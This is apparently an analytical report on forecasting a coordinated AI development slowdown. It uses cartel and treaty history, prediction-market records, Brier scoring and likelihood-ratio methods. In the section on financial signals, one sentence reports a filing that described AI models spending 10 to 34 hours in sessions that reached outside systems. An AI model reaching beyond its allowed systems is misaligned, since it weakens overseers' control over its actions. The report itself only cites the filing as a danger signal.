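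*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains how an agreement can seem to break down when nobody has cheated. In its model, companies cannot see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when customers buy less. If the price drops below a certain level, all the companies compete hard for a fixed time and then hold back again. They have to do this even when they suspect that weak demand was the cause, because a company that expected no punishment would cheat.

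A developer that saw a rival launch a surprisingly good model would face the same problem, since the rival might have broken a limit or found a better method. Suppose each of four honest rivals has a 5 percent chance every month (an invented figure) of appearing to breach the agreement. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent a month, and the first would come after about five months on average. An agreement that ended at the first suspicion would probably not last a year.

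The cartel records support Green and Porter's account of the problem more than their remedy, price wars. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels rarely relied on price wars and instead invested in information. European makers of cartonboard sent their order, production and sales figures to Fides, a Swiss company, which returned only the combined totals. An evaluator could do something similar for AI developers' use of computing power. In the American sugar industry, companies accused of cheating could defend themselves before an association, and members ignored or matched most violations. Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheating were more likely to.

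Failed attempts at agreement can also lead to lasting ones. Swedish brewers spent a decade in largely unsuccessful talks before they formed a cartel in 1894, and their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. The collapse of a first AI agreement would therefore not rule out a second.

These lifetimes are probably a poor guide to the average cartel, because researchers know mainly about those that prosecutors caught or that left good records. Most estimates are that authorities uncover 10 to 33 percent of cartels, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. The figures also exclude failed attempts to form a cartel. Cartels raise their members' profits directly, whereas a slowdown might not, so five years is a generous estimate for an AI agreement without legal backing.

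### Small agreements and shallow ones

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett uses two models to study treaties that no outside body can enforce. In the first, countries decide whether to sign, and the signatories choose the terms. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can use only punishments that they would not prefer to cancel through renegotiation. In both models, a treaty can do little better than no treaty when many countries share an environmental resource.

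A simplified example with five AI developers shows why an agreement to slow down may not include everyone. Suppose a developer loses 25 by slowing down, and its slowdown makes AI safer by an amount worth 10 to each of the five, including itself. No developer would slow down alone. If three slow down together, each gets 30 in benefits, for a net gain of 5. If one of them left, the other two would get only 20 each and would stop too, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth has no reason to join, because it gets 30 by staying out and would get only 15 (40 − 25) by joining. The agreement stops at three, although each developer would gain 25 if all five slowed down.

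If each party instead loses 45 by slowing, slowing is worthwhile only when all five take part. They would all sign, but each would gain only 5 overall. So in this example, an agreement has either few members or many members who each gain little. A shallow agreement, which asks each member to do very little, can also attract more members.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that how small a group must be to cooperate depends on the problem, with three countries too many in some cases and 200 few enough in others. The result also assumes no outside enforcement. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed countries' incentives by penalizing those that stayed out, and a law could do the same to AI developers.

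An AI slowdown is easier to arrange than most environmental agreements in that only a few companies have to agree, but harder in that holdouts gain more. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty still gets cleaner air, while a developer that stays out of a slowdown also takes the signatories' customers and may win the race.

### The AI industry's own attempts

The 2023 open letter produced no pause. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more successful but less demanding. The 16 original signatories promised to test their models for dangerous behavior, protect model weights, and publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits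 they had set themselves. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework. An edition that seems to date from early 2025 lists 20. Eleven of them (55 percent) had published a framework, or ten (50 percent) without xAI's, which was a draft. IBM and Samsung had published something that covered only part of the promise, and the other seven had not published a framework. Later publications would raise the rate.

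The five leading American developers did better, since all are among the eleven. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the summit, so it can have prompted only Meta and xAI to publish theirs. Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it. Nobody has shown that the promise to stop developing a dangerous model has changed a company's decision, and Anthropic has since weakened its pledge to pause.

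### A rough base rate

These cases cover ten attempts to hold back: the two by biologists, the four naval conferences, the ozone treaty, the cigarette ban, the 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments. Five produced a shared limit on what the rivals did. Seoul counts as a failure here because its signatories agreed on procedures but accepted no common limit.

The 50 percent success rate is too high for an AI forecast. If historians missed three failures for every one they recorded, which is a guess, the rate would be 5 in 25, or 20 percent. Attempts that relied on volunteers did worse than those in which governments imposed or signed the limit. Only one of the four volunteer attempts succeeded, and the same correction lowers that rate to 1 in 13, or about 8 percent. In the one that succeeded, scientists gave up a few months of work and no revenue. Either corrected rate could easily be wrong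 by a factor of two, because there are only ten cases and four of them involve the same navies.

The rates are for a whole attempt, however long it lasts, and a forecast for the next year also needs a sense of timing.

| Field | First prominent call for restraint | Agreement or law | Total time | Time from formal talks or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Summer 1973 | July 1974 | 1 year | 3 months |
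| Warships | December 1920 | February 1922 | 14 months | 3 months |
| CFCs | 1974 | September 1987 | 13 years | 9 months |
| Cigarette commercials | 1964 | April 1970 | 6 years | 9 months |
| Frontier AI | March 2023 | None by December 3, 2026 | More than 3½ years so far | No formal talks announced |

A long wait after the first alarm is normal, so the lack of an AI agreement since 2023 is only weak evidence that there won't be one. The successful cases took less than a year once rivals began formal talks or offered terms to a legislature. A formal negotiation with named participants would therefore be a much stronger signal than another endorsement, though judging by the naval record, even that might succeed only about half the time.

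### How far AI differs

Agreeing to hold back is harder in AI than in the fields where it has worked, because AI develops faster, is easier to hide, and offers the winner more. A government that caught a rival building an extra battleship had years to respond. Television commercials were public, so any violation was visible. No navy expected one ship to end the competition permanently.

The table lists these differences alongside the conditions that the successful cases shared. Where each item is placed is a judgment. The failed cases also met several of these conditions. The 2023 letter, for example, set a clear limit and still failed.

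| Condition | Five successes | Five failures | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals had to agree | Most; many laboratories in the DNA case | Naval talks only | Yes among American companies; less so with China |
| Holding back cost little, or someone compensated the losers | All, at least for the main parties | Mostly absent, except at Seoul | Absent; nobody has offered compensation |
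| Rivals or the public could see a breach | Most; slowly for CFCs | Naval talks only | Partly; launches are visible, training is not |
| The limit was clear | All | The 2023 letter and genome editing | No agreed measure or number |
| Someone could punish a breach or refusal | Most; weakly for DNA research | Naval talks only | Absent; the proposed law is an outline |
| The people in charge committed themselves | All | Mostly absent | Partly; Amodei and Altman, but not Zuckerberg or Trump |
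| Speed: rivals had time to respond to a breach | Yes | Naval talks only | Weeks or months |
| Secrecy: hiding was difficult or pointless | Mostly | Naval talks only | Hiding is possible and valuable |
| Size of prize: one breach could not win everything | Yes | Yes, except for the 2023 letter and perhaps Seoul | Some leaders believe that it could |

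## What forecasts and prediction markets have said, and how they scored

People have forecast pauses by AI developers since at least 2023, so there is now a small record to check. Nearly all of these forecasts are about a single company pausing, which is much easier to bring about than a joint slowdown.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, volunteers submit probabilities and the site combines them into one community forecast. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10 percent. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets with real money, and Manifold runs them with play money.

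### Will one company pause?

In the Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether a company would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The question drew 52 forecasters, and in January 2025 Metaculus resolved it as No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all…* (2024) covered a larger step. To resolve Yes, it required one of the three companies to announce before 2026 that it was halting every training run above a certain size, and to cite safety. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is a play-money market on the same event, and its rules add that "The length of the pause does not matter."

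Around October 2024, the Metaculus community forecast on this question was 5 percent, with 82 forecasters. It fell to 2.5 percent by mid-2025, with 85 forecasters, and to 0.1 percent by October 2025. Manifold's market, with 57 traders, was at 12 percent in the autumn of 2024 and 4 percent in February 2025. The public record contains no such announcement from any of the three companies before 2026.

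The Metaculus forecast fell at first because the deadline was getting closer. In October 2024 it was 5 percent with 15 months left, or about 0.3 percent a month. In mid-2025 it was 2.5 percent with six months left, or about 0.4 percent a month, so forecasters had not become more confident that the companies would keep training. By October 2025 they had become more confident, as the forecast was 0.1 percent with two and a half months left, or about 0.04 percent a month.

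### The Brier score

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. A forecast of 4 percent for an event that didn't happen scores 0.0016. A forecast of 10 percent for an event that did happen scores 0.81.

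The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when the forecaster states what he believes. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, which even an honest forecaster can't avoid. Someone who correctly gives many events a 10 percent chance will score 0.01 on the nine in ten that don't happen and 0.81 on the one that does, for an average of 0.09. A single score of 0.81 therefore doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. It is some evidence against the forecast, though, because an event with a 50 percent chance is five times as likely to happen as one with a 10 percent chance.

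| Event | Forecast | Score if it did not happen | Score if it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three companies announces a pause of all large training runs before 2026 | Metaculus, October 2024: 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | No, on the public record |
| Same event | Manifold, February 2025: 4% | 0.0016 | 0.92 | Same |
| Same event | Metaculus, mid-2025: 2.5% | 0.0006 | 0.95 | Same |
| One of four companies pauses any AI research for safety before 2027 | Kalshi, June 3, 2026: 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | Apparently Yes; settlement unconfirmed |
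| Same event | Kalshi, June 8, 2026: 13% | 0.02 | 0.76 | Same |
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | Polymarket, October 10: 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | Depends on the market's rules |

The excellent scores in the first three rows all come from one event, so they count as one success. The event was also easy to forecast, because no leading developer had ever done anything similar. A forecaster who assumed nothing would change would have scored a perfect 0.

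### Kalshi's contract

Kalshi opened its market on December 19, 2024. Under the contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, the market resolves yes if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". The terms set no minimum length for the pause or size for the model. If a qualifying pause happens early, Kalshi closes the market and pays out.

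ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) showed a price of 10 percent on June 3. *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, from the wallet provider Solflare, showed 13 percent on June 8. Ten weeks later, according to Forlini, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

On a plain reading of the terms, that was a Yes. But it is unclear whether Kalshi has settled the contract, and its published rules leave some room for doubt. The full terms accept company releases as well as reporting by *The New York Times*, so OpenAI's post would be enough. But the summary shown to traders on the market page, as reproduced from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, mentions only verification from the *Times*. Longterm Wiki therefore describes the contract as effectively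 a bet on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of article. Kalshi's staff decide the outcome, and the terms let them review it before paying and determine the payouts themselves if they can't establish the result.

The June forecasts could therefore score very badly or very well depending on one decision by Kalshi's staff. A forecast of 10 percent would score 0.81 if the staff accepted OpenAI's pause, and 0.01 if they rejected it and nothing else qualified before January. Anyone who uses this market to judge how well traders predict pauses needs to know how Kalshi settled it and why.

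The price also depended on what traders thought Kalshi would count as a pause. In January 2026 a trader called quinz described the question as "so weird" because companies already paused development and delayed models over safety. If Kalshi had counted those delays, the contract could have paid out at any time. By June it was widely known that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for months, but the price stayed low, so traders evidently didn't think a delayed release was enough.

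### The same pauses under different wordings

Prediction markets rely on resolution criteria, which define when an event has happened and can be too broad. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. The criteria counted him as out of power if he was prevented from fulfilling his duties, which might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator.

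Pauses by AI developers raise similar problems. Manifold's question *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts delayed product releases, which Kalshi's terms don't mention. The table applies four question wordings to events of 2026, even where a question's deadline had already passed. The entries are interpretations of the published rules, not official rulings.

| What had to happen | OpenAI's two-week pause, August | OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | Anthropic's postponed pretraining, disclosed in October | Meta's delayed Muse model |
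|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four companies pauses any AI research for safety (Kalshi) | Yes | Yes | Probably | No; Meta is not on the list |
| One of three companies pauses all training runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No; Meta is not on the list |
| A major company halts training or delays a product for safety (Manifold) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Three companies jointly commit to constrain capabilities (Metaculus) | No | No | No | No |

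The second row is hard to judge because companies don't define their pauses by the size of a training run. OpenAI's September pause covered its "most capable models", which are probably also its largest. Anthropic postponed one run, so the answer depends on whether it had any others of that size. In the third row, Manifold requires a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI is private, so it has no market capitalization.

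Only the last row concerns coordination, and every entry in it is No. Forecasters would be seriously mistaken to treat a high price in a single-company market as a sign that a joint slowdown was near.

When an event is disclosed can matter as much as when it happens. Frances's *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. Polymarket proposed resolving the market as No because nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline, and traders who had bet on Yes were furious.

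AI developers often disclose pauses weeks after they begin, so the same dispute could arise over a pause that started in December and became public in January. Under Kalshi's terms, the result depends on what its sources document on the expiration date, and later revisions don't count.

Polymarket's October contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training was priced at 40 percent on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On October 26, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Whether postponing a run that hasn't begun counts as a pause depends on the market's rules, so a forecaster would need to read them before treating the October price as a success or a failure.

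### Few traders, and insiders who may not trade

The Kalshi pause market was tiny. Its page showed a volume of $27,258 after 14 months, while ClearMarket's June snapshot showed a total of about $5,000, with $4 traded in the previous 24 hours. The two totals are consistent if Kalshi counts each contract at its $1 payout and ClearMarket counts what traders paid, an average of about 18 cents a contract.

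Other AI markets attract far more money. By August 14, traders had put more than $8.7 million into Kalshi's market on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports $6 million in bets on the timing of Anthropic's share offering.

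In a market this small, one modest order can move the price, so the rise from 10 to 13 percent in five days of June probably meant nothing. Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. In June, a trader who thought the true chance of a pause was 7 percent could pay 90 cents for a contract that paid $1 if there was no pause. The trader could expect to get 93 cents back in January, a return of 3.3 percent over seven months, before fees. Prices for unlikely events can therefore stay too high, and traders' real estimate in June may have been below 10 percent.

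Kalshi bars employees of the four AI companies and *The New York Times* from trading in this market, along with anyone who has important nonpublic information. OpenAI's staff knew about the July attack on Hugging Face and the company's response before the public did, but they could not legitimately trade on that information. The market therefore can't gather knowledge from the best-informed people, which is one of the things prediction markets are supposed to do.

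The ban has a good reason. In July a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 on Kalshi bets tied to Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, later ordered Kalshi to halt markets on what Trump would say. It warned that such contracts are easier to manipulate because they depend on "the discrete conduct of a person". The order didn't cover markets on AI pauses, but those also depend on decisions by a few people.

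An executive would be very unlikely to pause a company's training to win a bet. Kalshi sets an accountability level of $25,000 per trader, above which an exchange can question a position, while a month's delay could cost Anthropic billions. The more realistic danger is that an employee who already knows of a pause will bet on it. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Polymarket also bans such trading, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. Some insiders may trade anyway, so a large price rise without any public news deserves attention, though in a thin market a single enthusiastic buyer may have caused it.

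Company leaders also make forecasts, and they have more direct conflicts of interest. When Altman said in September that an agreement to slow development might be close, he could influence the talks he was describing, and a hopeful statement might encourage rivals to join. He gave no probability or deadline, so nobody can score his forecast.

### Forecasts of a joint step

The forecasting question closest to a coordinated slowdown is Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). For a yes, the companies had to commit before 2026 to constraining their AI's capabilities. When 53 people had made forecasts, Metaculus showed a 17.2 percent chance, and the middle half of the forecasts were between 6 and 20 percent. By mid-2025, 58 people had made forecasts and the figure had fallen to 10 percent.

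The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closest to such a statement. Signatories promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk limits, which a generous judge might count as a joint commitment to constrain capabilities. Forecasters evidently did not, since they still gave the event only a 10 percent chance a year later. The two forecasts score about 0.03 and 0.01 if Metaculus also excluded Seoul, and 0.69 and 0.81 if it counted Seoul.

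Manifold traders in early 2025 seem to have thought weak cooperation much more likely than a pause. They gave a 63 percent chance that OpenAI would announce by 2027 that it was cooperating with a major rival to reduce the pressure to race. They gave 16 percent to a voluntary pause in OpenAI's capabilities research before 2027, and 5 percent to an international pause on large training runs being in effect on January 1, 2028. The 16 percent estimate now looks too low, although OpenAI stopped only some of its research in 2026, and whether that counts as a pause depends on the market's rules.

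In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on how AI might develop by 2030. About 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI or policy took part. The organizers wrote four scenarios, which differed in how fast AI advanced and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. The experts listed and ranked indicators that would push the world toward each scenario. They then identified government policies and joint actions by laboratories that could affect the most important indicators, and small teams forecast the results.

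Only five or six people forecast each question, and Metaculus warned that the estimates had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them. Participants put the chance that more than ten developers would be near the front in 2030 at either 51 or 68 percent, with the lower figure apparently for a scenario with stricter policies on computer hardware. Each additional rival makes an agreement harder to keep, so policies that affect the number of developers could also affect the chance of a joint pause.

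One group wrote a detailed story, meant as an illustration rather than a prediction, of how a lasting pause might come about. In 2026 terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the public alarm brings governments together. The United States leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first, then complies because its access to computing supplies depends on joining. The laboratories do not arrange the pause. The group assumed that China was at least five years behind, but Amodei now puts the gap at no more than 6 to 12 months, so China would have far more to lose by accepting such a treaty. The institute that helped organize the workshop behind the story had just published the 2023 pause letter.

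There appears to be no public forecasting question on a joint slowdown that opened after Amodei's September essay. The Polymarket contract in October concerned Anthropic alone, and Kalshi's older contract pays if any one company pauses. A question that measured the chance of coordination would need to settle several points in advance:

- *Who has to take part.* At least two of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would be a reasonable minimum.
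- *What they have to do.* Each company publicly accepts a shared limit on training, internal use or release, or promises to accept one if named rivals do. A safety standard counts if it can hold a model back, because lawyers may prefer that label to "pause".
- *What doesn't count.* Endorsing an essay, admitting evaluators and pausing alone all fall short.
- *Which date matters.* The companies must announce the agreement before the deadline, even if the slowdown starts later.
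- *Who decides.* A named judge accepts statements from the companies as well as news reports.

Whether the companies keep the agreement needs a separate question with a later deadline, since outsiders may take months to discover a breach.

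## Turning the signals into a probability

Once a forecasting question has clear terms, five steps lead to a probability:

1. *Fix the event.* Choose the rung of restraint, the deadline and the evidence that will settle the question.
2. *Start from a base rate.* Ask how often comparable attempts have succeeded, before looking at recent news.
3. *Update on indicators.* Multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence that the base rate doesn't already include.
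4. *Check the result against a chain of conditions.* List what an agreement requires and estimate the chance of getting all of it.
5. *Revise on set dates.* Decide in advance when to look again and what would change the estimate.

This section uses the joint slowdown question proposed in the previous section as its example. By January 1, 2028, will at least two of the leading American developers publicly accept a shared limit, or promise to accept one if named rivals do? The lowest rung that counts is therefore the third, conditional commitments.

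### Updating from a base rate

Historical attempts at voluntary restraint succeeded roughly 8 percent of the time, after correcting for failures that historians never recorded. An AI agreement might also come after 2027, so we assume a base rate of 5 percent for this question.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the event will happen than if it won't. The update uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

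new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5 percent equals odds of 1 to 19. Suppose, for illustration, that the likelihood ratio is 3 for endorsements by chief executives, 2 for a serious incident, and 0.5 for a developer's new dependence on share markets. The product of these ratios is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the probability 3/22, or about 14 percent.

The historical cases give some support for the first ratio. The people in charge committed themselves in all five successful attempts and in one of the five failures, the Seoul commitments. Five cases are too few to show that this happens in every success, so a common correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the commitment and one without. The rates become 6/7 and 2/7, a ratio of 3. That is on the high side for September 2026, because the leaders in the successful cases negotiated or signed something,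 while Altman, Musk and Hassabis only replied to an essay.

The ratio of 0.5 is harder to defend. Shareholders who want growth might make a company less willing to slow down, but Anthropic had filed for its listing in June and would probably have gone public whether or not an agreement was coming, which would put the ratio closer to 1.

Every attempt counted in the base rate began with a public call for restraint, so another call has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability unless it comes from someone whose support is unusual.

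### When one event produces two signals

Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that, once we know whether an agreement is coming, one signal doesn't make another more likely. The 2026 signals don't meet that condition. Amodei gave the July attack as one of his two reasons for pacing, and AP notes that the industry's consensus also came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. The attack, the resignation and the endorsements were probably all part of the same wave of alarm.

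A forecaster should therefore ask how much the endorsements add once the incident is known. After an attack like July's, worried executives might call for a slower pace even if they would never sign anything. If that cuts the likelihood ratio for the endorsements from 3 to 1.5, the incident and the endorsements have a combined ratio of 3. Multiplying by 0.5 for the share market gives odds of 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7 percent, half the first estimate.

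| How the forecaster treats the evidence | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate signals (3 × 2 × 0.5) | 3 | 14% |
| Endorsements and incident count once (3 × 0.5) | 1.5 | 7% |
| Endorsements and incident count once, listing ignored (3 × 1) | 3 | 14% |
| Endorsements and incident separate, listing ignored (3 × 2 × 1) | 6 | 24% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, so an estimate of this kind is uncertain by at least a factor of three, even if everyone accepts the base rate.

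The warnings may also be tied to financing. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or financing event. Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself, for example, came out three days after the company confidentially filed for its share sale. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic launches models so often that almost anything it publishes will fall near a launch. It is still a reason to keep the ratio for such warnings low, since a company promoting its shares might issue them too.

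### A chain of conditions

The second method starts from what an agreement needs. Five conditions seem close to necessary: developers share the alarm, they can agree on terms, the law permits the deal, they can verify compliance, and every major rival takes part. If each condition has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent. A frightening event that convinced every developer would also make officials more willing to permit a deal and holdouts more willing to join. If the first condition has a probability of 0.6 and each later one has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold rises to about 25 percent. If all five always held or failed together, it would be 60 percent.

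Meeting some conditions makes others less likely, which lowers the figure. Companies may accept terms mainly because the terms are vague, and vague terms are hard to verify. If the probability of verification is only 0.3 once everyone has accepted the terms, and the other four probabilities stay at 0.6, the chance of meeting all five conditions falls to about 4 percent.

The remedy is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold. The figures below are judgments for the end of 2027, based on evidence up to December 3, 2026.

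| Condition | Chance, given those above it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared alarm | 0.8 | Most American leaders already express it |
| Acceptable terms | 0.4 | OpenAI has proposed a measure, but nobody has named a limit or offered compensation |
| Legal permission | 0.5 | The Justice Department offers meetings, but officials doubt the need for an exemption |
| Verification | 0.7 | Two companies have evaluators inside, though none checks pace |
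| No missing major rival | 0.5 | Meta rejects a pact, but two or three others might go ahead without it |

These probabilities multiply to about 6 percent. Raising each by 0.1 gives 13 percent, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 2 percent. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that readers who disagree can keep the table's structure and fill in their own probabilities, which shows exactly where they disagree.

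The 6 percent is close to the 7 percent from the likelihood ratios, but this is weak confirmation because the same reading of the evidence influenced both. Chains are biased toward low answers. Splitting a condition in two and giving each half 0.6 lowers the result without any new evidence, and ten conditions at 0.6 would give 0.6 percent. Including a condition that is not strictly necessary also makes the result too low. For example, companies that were frightened enough could sign first and fight the lawsuits later. If the two methods differ by more than a factor of two or three, the forecaster should look for a signal counted twice or a condition that an agreement could do without.

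### Which signals are worth watching

A high likelihood ratio does not make a signal useful if the signal hardly ever appears. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, cite earlier work that makes this objection to likelihood ratios and use a measure called the value of information instead. It relies on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 at a probability of 50 percent and 0 at certainty. If the current probability is p, the value of watching for a signal is

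H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

where q is the chance that the signal appears, p₁ is the probability of the event if it does, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't.

This example uses invented figures and a starting probability of 5 percent that developers will agree. If they are going to agree, there is a 50 percent chance that they will first ask the Justice Department to review a specific limit. If they are not, the chance is 5 percent. Because the ratio of these chances is 10, a request would raise the estimate to 34 percent, and its absence by the deadline would lower it to 2.7 percent. A second signal is a published draft of a treaty between the United States and China that limits training, which has a 2 percent chance of appearing if an agreement is coming and a 0.02 percent chance otherwise. The ratio is 100, so the draft would raise the estimate to 84 percent, but its absence would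 barely change it. Watching for the request provides 0.053 bits of expected information, about 15 times the 0.0036 bits from watching for the draft treaty.

Experts can help find good signals. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to build linked sets of questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, then judged how much each question would tell them about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the experts' questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. These judgments came from only eight people and concerned a different outcome, so they can't supply ratios for a slowdown, but they suggest that interviewing insiders and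 competition lawyers would work better than picking signals from the headlines.

AI systems are not yet a reliable substitute. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose an informative question for each of 293 prediction markets, then measured how far prices moved when the answers arrived. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only slightly outperformed a baseline with random timing. Newer models may do better.

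### The indicators, ranked

The signals below are ranked from best to worst, based on judgment, by how well they distinguish developers that will agree to a slowdown or pause from those that only talk about it.

| Indicator | What it measures in theory | Direction | How early it moves | How easily a company can fake it | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks with named rivals, or a proposed limit with a number | Whether there are terms that all sides accept | Strongly up | Weeks to months ahead | Hard, once rivals confirm | Absent; OpenAI proposed a measure without a number |
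| Request for legal clearance of a specific limit | Willingness to be bound | Strongly up | Months ahead | Hard; officials who could sue would see the plan | Companies asked only for a broad exemption |
| Evaluators with access to training schedules and computing records | How soon rivals would detect cheating | Up | Months ahead | Fairly hard | Access grew, but nobody checked pace |
| Restraint that costs revenue | Fear of racing, against the cost of delay | Up for a pause, slightly up for a deal | At the time or later | Possible; companies control their own calendars | Many pauses, no deal |
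| Government attitude | Legal cost, and the chance of a binding law | Either way | Months ahead | Hard | Opposition from Trump; no deal and no law |
| Serious incident | The danger of racing | Up for a pause, slightly up for a deal | Sudden | Hard to fake, easy to hide | Good for pauses, poor for deals |
| Size of the lead over rivals | The chance of winning, and how a pause would change it | Depends on the terms | Continuous | Easy, by hiding models | Near tie in September; no deal by December |
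| Fundraising, listings and computing contracts | What a delay costs and who can afford it | Mostly unclear | Contracts years ahead, revenue late | Hard, but ambiguous | Pauses came both before and after Anthropic raised money |
| Endorsement by a chief executive | Rivals' beliefs about one another | Slightly up | Early | Easy | Four leaders, no deal after eleven weeks |
| New model launch | Willingness to wait | Slightly down | Constant | Not applicable | Almost no information |

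Danger signals are the best of these for forecasting unilateral pauses, since incidents, tests and staff observations came before eight of the twelve pauses and delays in 2026. They are much less useful for forecasting an agreement, because a company can respond to its own incident without asking anything of its rivals.

Financial signals mostly show what developers can afford. Anthropic had enough money to wait and enough to race, so its bank balance was little help in predicting which it would choose. Its share sale was more useful because it required disclosures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the filing described models spending between 10 and 34 hours in sessions that reached outside systems. That information belongs with the danger signals.

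Competitive signals help forecast what kind of deal is possible, but not whether anyone will sign it. A near tie among American developers allows equal limits, and a lead over China of about six months caps how long those limits could last.

Government signals are the most closely tied to the decision, because a developer that intends to sign a limit on its output has to deal with competition law. The best single sign that talk is turning into agreement is therefore a request to competition authorities to clear specific terms.

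A signal's effect also depends on who needs convincing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI catastrophe expected to learn most from developments in alignment research, while a skeptical group expected to learn more from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. If the same holds among executives and officials, another visible incident would do more to persuade Zuckerberg or the White House than a worrying technical paper, which would mostly affect people who already want a slowdown.

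### Do costly acts really beat statements?

In theory, what developers do is better evidence than what they say. Spending on verification, asking for legal clearance, and restraint that reduces revenue seem especially informative. The record of 2026 supports this only with large exceptions.

Public statements about a slowdown now carry some legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. But the lawsuit creates about the same risk for sincere and insincere companies, so it does not make their statements easier to tell apart. It may also make silence harder to interpret, because a company that stops talking about a slowdown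 could be following its lawyers' advice while negotiations continue.

Spending on verification is weak evidence that a company would accept a slowdown if a company preparing to race would spend the same. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This makes its models harder to steal, which a racing company would want as much as a cautious one. Giving outsiders access to training schedules and computing records would be much better evidence.

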